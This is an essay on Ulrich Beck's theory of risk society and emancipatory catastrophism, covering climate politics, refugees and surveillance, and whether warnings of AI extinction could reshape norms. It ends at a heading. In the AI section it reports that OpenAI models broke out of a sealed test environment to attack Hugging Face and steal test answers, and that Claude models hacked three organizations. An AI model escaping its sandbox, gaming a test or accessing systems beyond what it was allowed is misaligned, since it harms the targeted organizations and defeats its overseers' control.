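# Ulrich Beck's emancipatory catastrophism and the politics of AI risk

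## Beck's theory of risk and his late turn to its benefits

Ulrich Beck (1944–2015) was a German sociologist known for the idea of the risk society, a society increasingly occupied with dangers of its own making. In his last years he made the more hopeful claim that when people expect a global catastrophe and talk about it, they form new ideas of what they owe one another across borders. He called this emancipatory catastrophism and developed it in relation to climate change. Warnings that advanced artificial intelligence could kill or permanently disempower humanity are also forecasts of a global catastrophe, so one can ask whether they might have similar effects. Beck never addressed that question, and applying his theory to it takes some care because he used several ordinary words, including "risk", in his own senses.

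Beck began studying law at Freiburg, then moved in 1966 to Munich, where he studied sociology, politics, philosophy and psychology and finished his doctorate in 1972 (Times Higher Education, *Ulrich Beck, 1944-2015*, 2015). He later held posts in Munich, London and Paris (LMU Munich, *Personal Data*). His major book, *Risikogesellschaft* (1986), translated as *Risk Society* (1992), came out in the year of the Chernobyl reactor accident. That coincidence earned him a reputation as a forecaster, according to Mythen and Walklate's *Not knowing, emancipatory catastrophism and metamorphosis* (2016). In their introduction to the English edition, Scott Lash and Brian Wynne put German sales at about 60,000 copies in five years, a figure few works of post-war social science have reached. Over the next two decades Beck extended the theory to climate change, financial crises and terrorism, and spoke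 of a *world* risk society, since no state can keep such dangers outside its borders.

### Dangers that come from success

Beck's *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of his 1986 book, opens with the claim that advanced societies systematically produce risks along with their wealth. His point was that, beyond accidents such as factory explosions, a great deal of harm comes from products that work and that everybody buys. *Living in the world risk society* (Beck 2006), a lecture at the London School of Economics, gives the example of CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators because they cooled things very well. In 1974, some forty-five years after their discovery, the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. Nobody could have suspected this at the start, and the damage grew as more CFCs were sold.

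In *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), Beck argued that the new threats result from the successes of modernization rather than its errors. If that is right, fixing faults will not remove them, because a danger that grows with an industry's output will keep growing while the industry is healthy. It also means that science, business and the state are among the sources of the danger, even though the public looks to them for protection. Beck described their public standing as sliding "from trustee to suspect".

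The claim fits carbon dioxide and CFCs perfectly, but it fits Chernobyl, the accident that helped make the book famous, less well, because a flawed reactor design and operators' mistakes played a large part in that accident. Beck could correctly answer that only a society with a successful nuclear industry can have a nuclear accident, but this stretches the meaning of "success" rather far.

Beck argued that global risks have no fixed location, cannot be calculated from past experience, and cause losses that money cannot make good. The last feature does the most damage to existing institutions, because nobody can pay for an irreversibly altered climate the way an insurer pays for a burnt house. Here Beck followed the French scholar François Ewald, who argued that compensation gives way to precaution, with governments trying to prevent harms whose existence no one has yet proved.

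### Risk, and the power to define it

Engineers and insurers usually treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Beck thought this left out the politics. For him, "risk means the anticipation of catastrophe", and the catastrophe must be one that human decisions could cause, so he classed an earthquake as a danger rather than a risk. Once a bomb goes off, that attack is a catastrophe and no longer a risk, but there is still the risk of another attack. In his 2008 paper *World at Risk*, Beck pointed to the Australian election of late 2007, where he saw the expectation of a climate catastrophe sway voters, few of whom could have felt its effects. He cited no survey of those voters, so the case illustrates his definition but proves little about elections.

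Critics told Beck that rich Europeans were fretting over luxury risks in the safest societies on earth. He replied that it is irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer, because people who anticipate disaster feel compelled to act. But if anticipation is enough to make people act, a false alarm can reorganize politics as thoroughly as a true one. Beck himself gave the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded at least partly to prevent terrorists from getting weapons of mass destruction, though they could not know whether that would happen.

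*Organized irresponsibility* is a condition in which those who decide on a risk do not answer to those who bear it. Climate change is the standard case. In *Emancipatory catastrophism*, Beck (2015) wrote that the people whose decisions produce most of the emissions and the people who will lose their land to the sea "belong to different worlds". The latter have no real part in the decisions. Beck had used the phrase since a 1988 book, where the emphasis was somewhat different. Science, business and politics produce a threat jointly, so each has authority over part of it and none is liable for the whole. He later applied the phrase to global financial markets, where no single player can redirect capital flows and no world government exists to curb them. The two versions are compatible but call for different remedies. Divided authority requires putting someone in charge, while people excluded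 from decisions need a vote, or at least standing in court.

Beck used the term *relations of definition* for the rules and powers that determine who gets to say what counts as a risk. He modelled it on Marx's relations of production. Control over definitions gives power over those exposed to danger, just as ownership of factories gives power over workers. Beck divided the idea into four groups of questions: who determines that a product is hazardous and where responsibility lies; what people know about causes and who may demand information from whom; what counts as proof when all the knowledge is contested; and who decides on compensation and precaution.

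Genetically modified food shows why the burden of proof matters. Beck distinguished a philosophy of laissez-faire, under which a crop is safe until someone proves it dangerous, from a philosophy of precaution, under which nothing is safe until someone proves it harmless. The same plant with the same laboratory results can therefore be treated as safe under one and unsafe under the other. When the evidence is thin, whoever carries the burden of proof loses, and the law has usually assigned that burden before any scientist testifies.

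The last of these terms, *cosmopolitization*, is the factual entanglement of distant people through shared risks, whether or not they want it. (Beck's earlier texts spell it "cosmopolitanization".) He distinguished it from cosmopolitanism, the moral ideal that Immanuel Kant and others urged humanity to pursue. His most detailed example was the respiratory disease SARS, which spread from China in 2002 and 2003. The Chinese government at first played down the outbreak, which only caused alarm abroad. By Beck's account, the authorities eventually submitted to international risk management, while doctors in Hong Kong and other Asian cities found themselves working in one network with the World Health Organization and the Centers for Disease Control in Atlanta. None of them needed to hold cosmopolitan opinions for this to happen. Beck also quoted the anthropologist Aihwa Ong, who found that controlling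 the infection had given authoritarian measures a new legitimacy, so entanglement alone does not make people freer.

### The lecture of 2006

Beck tried out the hopeful argument years before he named it. In the London lecture, he responded to what he called a widespread feeling of doom by asking whether world risk society has an "enlightenment function". He meant that the public can learn from a threat what no party, movement or sociologist has managed to teach it. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, television viewers saw within days the poverty of Black Americans that broadcasters normally avoid showing. Threats also force people who would rather ignore each other to talk. Companies can no longer build a power plant without protest from the neighbours, so people outside the boardroom get some say in decisions they used to have no part in. Beck called this an involuntary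 democratization. He even credited two earthquakes at the end of the 1990s with reconciling Greeks and Turks.

Beck blurs risk and catastrophe here. Katrina and the earthquakes had already happened, and by his own definition a catastrophe that has happened is no longer a risk. The earthquakes were not even the result of human decisions. He could say that each disaster feeds the expectation of the next, as he said of terrorism. But the evidence in the lecture is mostly about the power of disasters, which is separate from the power of forecasts.

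In the political half of the lecture, Beck argued for what he called *cosmopolitan realpolitik*. Realpolitik ordinarily means that a state pursues its interests without much regard for morals. Beck argued that even a government that cares only about its own country now has reason to bind itself to others, because none can deal with global risks alone. Through these "golden handcuffs", as he called them, it also recovers powers it had lost, for instance over mobile capital. In 2008 he added that, to protect themselves from climate change, rich countries must take account of the poor in their own decisions.

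He saw how this could fail. The living would bear the costs of climate policy, while their distant descendants would enjoy the benefits. The United States would have to pay "gigantic sums" to China, its main rival, and superpowers that believe in their own autonomy find such bargains unattractive anyway. Beck also said in the lecture that most people seem to choose security over freedom when faced with the choice, and that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 he saw a growing readiness, even in democracies, to drop the ban on torture. In 2006 he left open whether fear enlightens people or brutalizes them.

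### From the side effects of goods to the side effects of bads

On 8 July 2014 Beck gave a public lecture in Seoul titled "Emancipatory Catastrophism", and a revised version was published as an article in *Current Sociology* in 2015. Han and Yun (2014), in *Introduction*, say that an address he gave in Potsdam in November 2013 already contained the idea. They report that in Seoul he argued against both apocalyptic pessimism about the climate and the belief that experts could solve the problem from above by technical means.

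Beck's earlier theory followed the harmful side effects of goods such as cheap energy, while his late thesis follows the beneficial side effects of "bads" such as climate risk. The benefit comes from people talking about such dangers, since floods and droughts themselves help no one. Through this talk, people arrive at an idea of goods they hold in common, and with it a *normative horizon*, a shared expectation of what ought to be done, which may exist before any law or institution enforces it. Beck described the process in three steps. First, the prospect of catastrophe violates norms that people hold sacred. This causes an "anthropological shock" that permanently marks their consciousness, and a "social catharsis" of public reflection follows.

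This claim is modest, which makes it hard to test. Beck wrote that the expectation of reform persists "even if it fails at conferences and in politics", so a collapsed climate summit does not count against him. Evidence against him would have to show that the shared expectation never formed, or that it formed only among people who already held it. He was bolder about timing. In 2006 he treated the chance of a new beginning as something people often fail to see or use. By 2015 he maintained that climate change had already altered how people live, think and do politics, although he hedged by calling climate risk an emancipatory catastrophe "so far!"

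Beck called the kind of change he had in mind *metamorphosis*, in German *Verwandlung*, the title of Kafka's story about a salesman who wakes up as an insect. It is a change in the framework within which people understand and make change, and it arises unplanned, as a side effect. In *How Climate Change Might Save the World*, Beck distinguished it from evolution, reform and revolution. He used "evolution" to mean slow, steady change toward an aim, which is closer to the popular idea of progress than to Darwin's theory. Revolutionaries have a doctrine and strike at a particular time and place. Metamorphosis has no aim or doctrine and happens through everyday practices, often unnoticed. Beck did not explain how reform differs, but presumably a reformer changes rules on purpose within the existing framework, whereas in a metamorphosis the framework itself shifts without anyone intending it.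 Beck's last book, *The Metamorphosis of the World* (2016), adds the case of China, which has gone from poor to rich and from closed to open since the Cultural Revolution. He counted this as mere "transformation" because it followed a path that people could already describe.

In his clearest example, the Nazi state killed Jews in accordance with its own law, and courts did not ordinarily judge an act by a law made after it. After 1945 the killing retroactively became a crime against humanity. Beck thought this changed people's sense of what any law could permit, as well as the law itself. The example is strong evidence that such shifts run deep, but weak evidence that they are unplanned, since the victorious governments deliberately drafted the new charges and set up the tribunal at Nuremberg.

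Beck's late turn developed hopes already present in his earlier theory, so it was not a conversion from gloom to optimism. Mythen and Walklate point out that Beck had always disliked preachers of catastrophe. In his 2018 review of *The Metamorphosis of the World*, Mythen finds the older theory of risk throughout Beck's last book, with its hopes stated more boldly. He also warns against treating metamorphosis as inherently good. Beck made the same point, saying that climate politics could produce new imperial orders and that the danger of "climate colonialism" was very real.

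Beck died of a heart attack on 1 January 2015, aged 70, according to DW's *Sociologist Ulrich Beck dead* (2015). He had not finished the book, which was to be the first of three. John Thompson, Albert Gröber and Beck's wife, the sociologist Elisabeth Beck-Gernsheim, filled the gaps in the manuscript, so some passages may not be wholly in his words. The present politics of AI risk began after his death. In the 2006 lecture he had mentioned artificial intelligence in a single sentence, along with genetic modification and communications technology, as something that could put the means of war into private hands unless governments acted together. His writing on digital surveillance comes closest to the subject. Gemma Curto's review, *Beck, Ulrich, The Metamorphosis of the World*, for the British Society for Literature and Science, describes a chapter on Edward Snowden's exposure of the American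 surveillance programme PRISM, which Beck treated as an emancipatory catastrophe.

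## How the expectation of catastrophe is supposed to create new norms

Beck's 2015 article states the mechanism in one sentence and illustrates it with one example. Violated norms can lead to an anthropological shock, then a social catharsis, and then a new normative horizon. None of these steps follows automatically from the one before, though Beck said so explicitly only about the catharsis.

### From violated norms to a new horizon

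The process starts with unwritten norms. For example, people expect their country to still be above water in a hundred years, but they notice this expectation only when somebody predicts otherwise. Beck never listed these norms, but he wrote that they depend on the moral traditions of East Asia, Europe, Africa or the United States. People in different places can therefore feel that the same forecast violates their norms for different reasons. Beck wanted to find out what people regard as intolerable, and he denied prescribing a European morality to everyone else.

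Beck had spoken of "anthropological shock" since the 1980s, when he applied the term to Chernobyl. His 2015 definition requires many people to feel that they have been through something horrendous that will mark their memories for good and change their future irrevocably. Ordinary worry about the climate falls well short of that. In his last book, *The Metamorphosis of the World*, he added that images of disasters circulating worldwide trigger the shock, because the risks themselves are invisible. Mythen, in a review of the book, finds this a little mechanical, pointing out that a few owners control much of the news media and that outsiders have manipulated social media on a large scale.

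In Aristotle's theory of tragedy, catharsis purges pity and fear. Beck's version is closer to thinking: people connect things they had kept apart. He insisted that the event alone does not bring this about. It takes *carrier groups*, the activists, scientists, artists and others who give a danger its public meaning, and they have to answer several questions:

- What is the threat? Is it death, illness, economic breakdown or moral ruin?
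- Who are the victims, and how do they relate to the people watching?
- Who is responsible?
- What should everyone do about it, from the global community down to individuals?

People can see the same flood as an act of God that hit some unlucky people near a river, with nobody to blame and a higher levee as the remedy, or as the result of other people's emissions and a housing market that put the poor on low ground. Beck's argument depends heavily on how the victims relate to the audience, because a norm of justice can cover only the people whose suffering the audience regards as its concern.

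If the carrier groups succeed, people come to expect a reform of the economy, law and politics, and they regard it as urgent, morally required and politically possible. An audience that accepts the forecast, the blame and the remedy but thinks the remedy is politically impossible despairs instead of expecting reform.

### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina struck the coast of Louisiana on 29 August 2005. In his London lecture Beck had been interested in what television showed, but by 2015 he was looking at what scholars and activists wrote afterwards. Researchers had documented for years that floods hurt some groups more than others. Yet floods were considered natural, and according to Beck nobody had treated them as an issue for the environmental justice movement, which asks who has to live with pollution and similar harms. After Katrina, the separate discussions of ecological danger and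 American racism came together. The sociologists Quincy Thomas Stewart and Rashawn Ray wrote of a "race flood" that had been running through American institutions since colonial times.

Beck then quickly extended this point to the whole world, writing that Katrina made the connection between climate change and global social justice obvious. He left the reasoning implicit, but it seems to be that if race helps determine who drowns in New Orleans, and a warmer climate brings more such floods, then the same question of justice arises between rich and poor countries.

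The evidence for the first link is decent. Beck cites work published between 2006 and 2011 that treats flooding as a matter of inequality in New Orleans, Cape Town and Britain. For the global link, he relies on a 2009 list by the geographer Gordon Walker of studies that use the language of environmental justice in South Africa, Taiwan, Sweden, Israel and elsewhere. But three of the nine works on the list came out before 2005 and two more in 2005, the year of Katrina, and the Swedish one is about children's exposure to nitrogen dioxide. Environmental justice was already spreading abroad when Katrina hit, so the list cannot show that Katrina spread it.

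Nearly all of this evidence also concerns academics and activists, many of whom presumably already cared about racial inequality. Beck offers no measure of what other Americans concluded. Mythen doubts that the disaster did anything tangible to redistribute wealth or security.

As in the 2006 lecture, Beck was using an event as evidence for a thesis about anticipation. His definition of the shock even requires people to feel they have been subjected to an event. In *Towards cosmopolitan middle-range theorizing* (2015), the sociologist Anders Blok reads Beck as saying that the gap between future risk and present catastrophe may itself mobilize people, presumably because there is still something to save. That gives people a reason to act on a forecast, but it does not explain how a forecast could permanently mark their memories.

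Uwe Lübken, one of a group of scholars who met Beck in Munich in 2010, suggests a better repair in Culver, Egner and colleagues' *Revisiting Risk Society* (2011). He observes that people now see natural disasters as previews of the future climate. On this view, Katrina shocked people both as a disaster and as an example of what scientists were forecasting. Climate change regularly produces such examples. A danger that produced none would have to shock people through forecasts alone, and Beck's article contains no worked example of that. Lawrence Culver, a historian in the same group, gives a close example. During the Cold War, many people feared that nuclear weapons could destroy civilization at any moment, and governments signed treaties to limit them, but Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the weapons could do.

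### Side effects that somebody intends

Beck described the new norms as an unintended side effect of global risk and denied that they were the goal of any party or ideology. But in the same article he attributed the catharsis to carrier groups who work deliberately to produce it, as did the activists who connected flooding with racism.

The two claims can both be true if "unintended" refers to the people who produce the danger. Oil companies did not set out to create a movement for climate justice, and Beck remarked that industries advance the metamorphosis they are trying to hold back. One could add that each activist pursues a fairly local goal and nobody plans the combined result. Beck might have accepted this weaker reading, but it makes the hidden effects he describes much less mysterious. It also makes the outcome depend on which groups do the work, how well they do it and who works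 against them.

Beck wrote that the catharsis comes from carrier groups "engaging successfully", but he said little about what makes them succeed. He also suggested that popular culture can convey a danger's meaning, and mentioned comics, blockbuster films and science fiction. In *Emancipatory Catastrophism and the Speculative Imagination*, Goode (2018) applied this suggestion to climate fiction and to journalism about green technology. He contrasted Beck's frame with two rivals, "elite catastrophism" and "technological solutionism". So the stories that are supposed to spread a sense of global justice compete with others that don't.

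Marc Hudson put the complaint more rudely in a blog post, *Emancipating who from what?*. He called the thesis wishful thinking and objected that the historical actor it needs does not exist. Environmentalists had presented climate change as a chance for social renewal since the 1980s, he wrote, and they lost. His objection about the actor is stronger than his charge that Beck assumes people will act once they have the information. That charge is unfair, since the idea of carrier groups is that information is not enough.

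Scientists are also carriers, and they have their own interests. Heike Egner, a geographer in the Munich group, asked Beck whether people live in a risky world mainly because he had staged it as one by inventing the notion of risk society. After a long pause, he partly agreed. Egner noted that risk researchers try to produce security while insisting on the importance of their subject, not least to get funding. Her colleague Cheryl Lousley raised an objection nearly opposite to Hudson's. At the time, Beck spoke of an "enforced" cosmopolitization, which she thought left people no political agency. Beck's 2015 account of carrier groups partly answers her objection.

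Even a successful carrier group may change what people think is right without changing who gets what. Ana María Vara made this point in one of five commentaries published with Beck's article. In her example, Bolivia, Chile and Argentina were expected to supply lithium for electric cars, while Japan, Germany and South Korea would supply the technology. Vara argued that people must see such an inequality as wrong, but that the relationship changes only when the weaker side also gains some power to negotiate its terms. Beck (2015), in *Author's reply*, called this an important step beyond his own position.

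### The climate record as a test

In that reply, Beck also called emancipatory catastrophism "an empirical fact". If so, it should be possible to test it, and much has happened since his death to test it against.

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015. Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave it. Joe Biden brought the country back in, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming, the lower of the agreement's two limits. National pledges put the world on course for 2.6°C this century, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). To keep the overshoot as small as possible, emissions would have to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and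 2035. The new pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

But the same summary also reports that, since Paris, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, and there is evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Beck would have counted the solar boom as evidence for his theory, as he did China's promotion of renewable energy. But he also said that Western climate sceptics were violating their own economic interests. If so, self-interest could explain much of the boom without any shock or catharsis.

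How governments behave when they fall short may be more revealing, because a government that recognizes a norm usually makes excuses for breaking it. By that measure, the second American withdrawal counts against Beck's argument, since the order's title, "Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements", is closer to a boast than an excuse.

The UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026, COP31, is more favourable to Beck's argument, even though it ended without its main decision. According to European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026), a small group of countries blocked any language on fossil fuels, and a larger majority refused a text without it. Countries that prefer no agreement to one that omits fossil fuels are treating the need to address them as a norm. However, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give a different account in *'Antalya pact'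 at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. They blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out, and report that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite their grievances over climate finance and the EU's carbon border charges. If they are right, countries at the conference held two ideas of climate justice, one about ending fossil fuels and the other about who pays, rather than the common horizon Beck expected.

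Beck saw part of the difficulty. He wrote that there is a huge difference between change that happens without anyone recognizing it and a lot of talk about change while little happens, but he did not say how an observer could tell them apart. He also allowed that global inequality might increase while the norm of equality spreads, and that metamorphosis is open-ended and may be reversible. These qualifications are sensible, but together they make the theory equally compatible with progress, stagnation and reversal.

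Beck's handling of another commentary illustrates the problem. Zhifei Mao observed that after the loss of the Malaysian airliner MH17 in 2014, Chinese investors paid attention to how the disaster would affect China's market. This could be evidence that people respond to a distant disaster by thinking of their own country. Beck, following Mao, took it as an example of the "inclusiveness" of metamorphosis, in which the nation continues to exist within the new framework.

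To be falsifiable, the thesis would have to make specific predictions in advance. It might predict that after a shock, people who had shown no interest in climate justice will start to expect it, in several countries and for longer than a news cycle, or that governments that openly defy this expectation will suffer politically at home. Mythen, who is sympathetic to Beck, leaves the testing of "social catharsis" and "anthropological shock" to future researchers.

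"Emancipatory" is also a strange name for the process if it can run backwards. Daniel Levy, who worked with Beck on his climate project, objected to the word in *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism* (2016) because it implies a good outcome and linear development, an assumption Beck had criticized in older theories of progress. Levy proposed "cosmopolitan catastrophism" instead. Beck had died by then, but he had already denied in his reply that metamorphosis has a direction, so the objection applies more to the label than to the theory. But the new label leaves out the claim that the effects are liberating, and that claim is what made the thesis worth arguing about.

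Levy also explains better than Beck why failure to uphold a norm need not refute it. He argues that human rights carry political weight because the media widely report failures to protect them. People can be scandalized by a violation only if they believe the norm exists. To test for a climate norm, then, one would look at whether broken pledges and failed summits cause outrage, and whether that outrage spreads beyond the people who attend summits.

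### The same alarm with different results

Shinichiro Asayama accepted that the prospect of catastrophe moves people, but asked in what direction. Asayama (2014), in *Catastrophism toward 'opening up' or 'closing down'?*, contrasts Beck's thesis with an "apocalyptic catastrophism" that feeds demand for geoengineering as a technical fix. In Beck's summary, the argument for geoengineering starts from the fear of tipping points, beyond which the climate changes abruptly and irreversibly. Advocates declare an emergency, add that cutting emissions will not be enough to avert it, and conclude that engineers must intervene in the climate directly. Discussing who caused the problem, or who would bear the side effects of the intervention, then appears to be a waste of time.

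Beck suggested calling this "technocratic catastrophism" and admitted that it might win. His main objection was that its advocates ignore the harms that geoengineering would itself produce and distribute, and the resistance those harms would provoke. That is a good objection, and *Geoengineering in Germany and South Africa* pursues it by comparing how scientists in the two countries imagine the risks. It finds that their views differ by location, and considers whether even the dystopian idea of blocking the sun might draw attention to inequality. But Beck also replied that the technocratic vision "stands against the empirical facts" because emancipatory catastrophism was already happening, which was the very claim Asayama had questioned.

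The temptation Asayama described remains. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) estimates that about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide are removed from the air each year, mostly by planting forests, and reports that significant money is going into ocean-based and engineered methods. In Antalya, the draft that left out fossil fuels included language on carbon capture and removal. This was a small example of a technical remedy replacing a political one, though most countries rejected it.

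Egner doubts an earlier step in the argument. Beck had told the Munich group that global risk confronts everyone with an imperative, "cooperate or fail". She asked why people should agree on what threatens them, or on what would count as failing. After the Fukushima reactor accident of March 2011, Germany turned sharply against nuclear power, while Sweden, France, the United States and even Japan responded more moderately, although these countries have much in common. Egner called the imperative optimistic, if not naive, and perhaps a specifically German notion.

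She wrote four years before the 2015 article, in which Beck's appeal to many moral traditions reads as an answer to critics such as her. The appeal explains how people everywhere might feel violated, but it gives no reason to think they will agree on a remedy. One of Beck's own examples supports her. He suggested that it may be reasonable to shut down all nuclear plants, whether or not they are safer than the Japanese ones, because closing them solves the problem of spent fuel. He did not mention that nuclear plants produce electricity with very little carbon, which someone equally alarmed about the climate might have considered most important.

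The refugee crisis of 2015 shows that a single shock can produce opposite responses. By then the war in Syria had displaced about 11 million people. Mythen and Walklate describe how a photograph of a drowned three-year-old, Aylan Kurdi, helped to force European leaders to act. Crowds at German railway stations greeted refugees with toys and chocolates. David Cameron, the British prime minister, had preferred to pay for camps in the region, but gave way and agreed to admit 20,000 people over five years. Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister, saw the same refugees but took a very different view of how they related to his own public, defending closed borders as a way "to keep Europe Christian".

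On 13 November 2015, attackers with connections to the Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris. After a Syrian passport was found near one of the bodies, speculation spread quickly that the killers were Syrian migrants. The speculation was false, but several governments still tightened their borders, and Sweden, which had been taking refugees, declared that it had no room for more. Mythen and Walklate conclude that the patchy response suggests Beck's thesis has limits, though they express some hope that new and progressive responses will follow.

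A civil war is hardly the kind of global risk Beck had in mind, so the case is an imperfect test of his argument. Even so, the order of events fits that argument poorly. The wave of solidarity followed a photograph of a death that had already occurred. After the Paris attacks, people feared attacks that had not yet happened, which is risk in Beck's sense, and that fear helped to close the borders.

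## Whether warnings about AI can produce the shock

Beck came closest to describing a shock without a disaster when he wrote about Edward Snowden, who in 2013 revealed how American intelligence was monitoring digital communications around the world. In *The Digital Freedom Risk*, Beck noted that the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima had started a public debate about nuclear power, whereas no catastrophe had started the debate about surveillance. For Beck, the catastrophe would be complete control over everybody's information, and it could happen without anyone noticing. People knew of the danger only because Snowden, who had access to the secrets, had told them.

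Beck called public awareness of "digital freedom risk" extremely fragile. Losing one's privacy does not hurt the way a flood or an illness does, so nothing physical keeps reminding people of the danger. Other fears also draw attention away from it. In *Five minutes with Ulrich Beck*, Beck (2014) described a "competition between the giants of risk", in which terrorism "beats" digital freedom just as financial risk "beats" climate risk.

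Beck then looked for someone with an interest in keeping attention on the danger and found few candidates. The state was doing the spying, so it had little reason to help. Ordinary users relied on digital media as if they were extra senses. That left people inside the system, and Beck asked whether the law should oblige the big digital companies to accept a whistleblowers' union and a duty of resistance at work.

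Most of this also applies to the risk of extinction from AI, though Beck never made the connection. No physical catastrophe has made the danger visible, and many worried people use the technology every day. But even Beck's best example of a shock without a disaster, Snowden's disclosures, depended on documents about surveillance that was already happening. A researcher who warns of extinction can offer documents about a company but can only give an opinion about the catastrophe.

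Other scholars have applied Beck's wider theory to AI for different purposes. Følstad and Brandtzaeg, in *Risk Society and AI*, use it to argue for assessing the trustworthiness of AI across society rather than one system at a time, and for open research that involves the wider community and so helps the public trust AI. They mention his hope that existential threats might bring states and campaigners together, but do not test it. They also write that he did not address digital technology, but he did so in the Snowden essay. Vulpe, Rughiniș and colleagues, in *AI and cybersecurity*, used Beck's theory to analyse the magazine WIRED and found that its coverage favoured technical solutions and often left out ordinary people and non-Western voices. Neither paper examines whether fear of an AI catastrophe has liberating side effects.

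### Climate change and extinction as things to fear

Katzenstein (2025), in *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, treats both as mixtures of calculable risk and deeper uncertainty. He does not ask which is more likely to shock people in Beck's sense, so the comparison below is largely an inference from Beck's definitions.

The most obvious difference is visible harm. Katzenstein describes daily news of droughts, fires and melting glaciers, which are small samples of what scientists expect more of. Human extinction has no small sample, though there are incidents in which AI models escape control. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, detected an attack on its systems. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the attackers were models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They had broken out of a sealed test environment to steal the answers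 to a test, and nobody had told them to. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, then checked its own records and found that its Claude models had hacked into three organizations.

An American advocacy group called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". The attack resembles the feared catastrophe in its cause, since the models did something their makers had not wanted. But the damage was limited, and seeing it as a preview of extinction requires accepting an argument about what far more capable models would do. Connecting a flood with carbon emissions also requires an argument, but flood victims are already suffering the kind of harm that climate warnings are about.

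Experts also agree less about AI than about climate change. Katzenstein notes that climate scientists still disagree about the speed and amount of warming, but not about whether it is happening. AI researchers disagree about whether there is any serious danger of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* examines at length, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The disagreement among experts may matter less than it seems. Katzenstein quotes the political scientist Bentley Allan, who argues that climate scientists set the political agenda by describing an uncertain but potentially catastrophic threat, and not necessarily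 by making it calculable.

The scholarship Beck cited on Katrina took about six years to appear, and people who expect an AI catastrophe within two years would consider that far too slow. But a short deadline also removes an obstacle Beck saw in climate policy, where the living make sacrifices to benefit their distant descendants. Anyone who expects disaster within a decade has a selfish reason to prevent it.

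Extinction would also leave nobody to learn from it. In the Snowden essay, Beck expected people to discover global norms *ex post*, through public shock at their violation. With extinction, people would have to learn the lesson beforehand, from forecasts or some smaller disaster. If AI permanently disempowered humanity without killing it, survivors could learn the lesson, but like the subjects of Beck's perfect surveillance, they might learn it too late to act on it.

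Finally, Katrina raised a question of justice because the flood hurt some groups more than others. Extinction from AI would kill everyone, so the injustice would have to lie in the decision to risk it, which a few companies make for everyone else without their consent.

### What alarming messages do to people

Critics often complain that warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

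The doom headlines raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 points in June. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In May, readers of the doom headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants generally thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

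Beck's competition between risks therefore doesn't seem to occur within individual readers, at least during one survey. It could still occur in newsrooms and parliaments, where time is scarcer. A quarter of a point is also far short of an experience that marks people for life, though it would be unfair to expect five headlines to produce one.

Becoming more worried is different from acting. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 American adults which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last, and even among people aged 18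 to 24 it ranked only fourth.

These results call for some caution. Some of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and their paper argues for a campaign about jobs and children. They also tested only a small number of messages, and one unpopular message lowered the result for the whole mental-health theme. The method ranks messages against one another, so some people could still respond to a message that came last. The main limitation is that participants were predicting their own behaviour. The researchers' focus groups give a reason to doubt such predictions, because people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

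Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers that resemble nothing in their lives. They acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion even though nuclear war is also an existential threat. They attribute this to viewers' familiarity with pictures of Hiroshima and to the many millions of people who had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a film can remind people of a past disaster far more easily than it can substitute for one they have never experienced.

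A much larger study, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024), tested eleven climate interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. It measured what people did as well as what they said. Making people feel negative emotions about the climate raised their willingness to share information on social media by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention. Participants could also choose to screen up to eight pages of numbers, a tedious task, and each completed page paid for a real tree. But no intervention increased the number of trees, and negative emotion was one of four that appeared to reduce it.

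Part of the reason may be that these four interventions took the longest, which left participants with less patience for the task. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions increased tree planting, but the negative emotion intervention did not. It also reduced support for climate policy among people with low to moderate belief in climate change. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, identified other, more effective strategies, although telling people their carbon footprint had no effect.

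No one has run the tree-planting test with warnings about AI. If the same pattern holds, frightening posts about AI should spread widely but lead to little action that takes effort.

### The warnings of 2026

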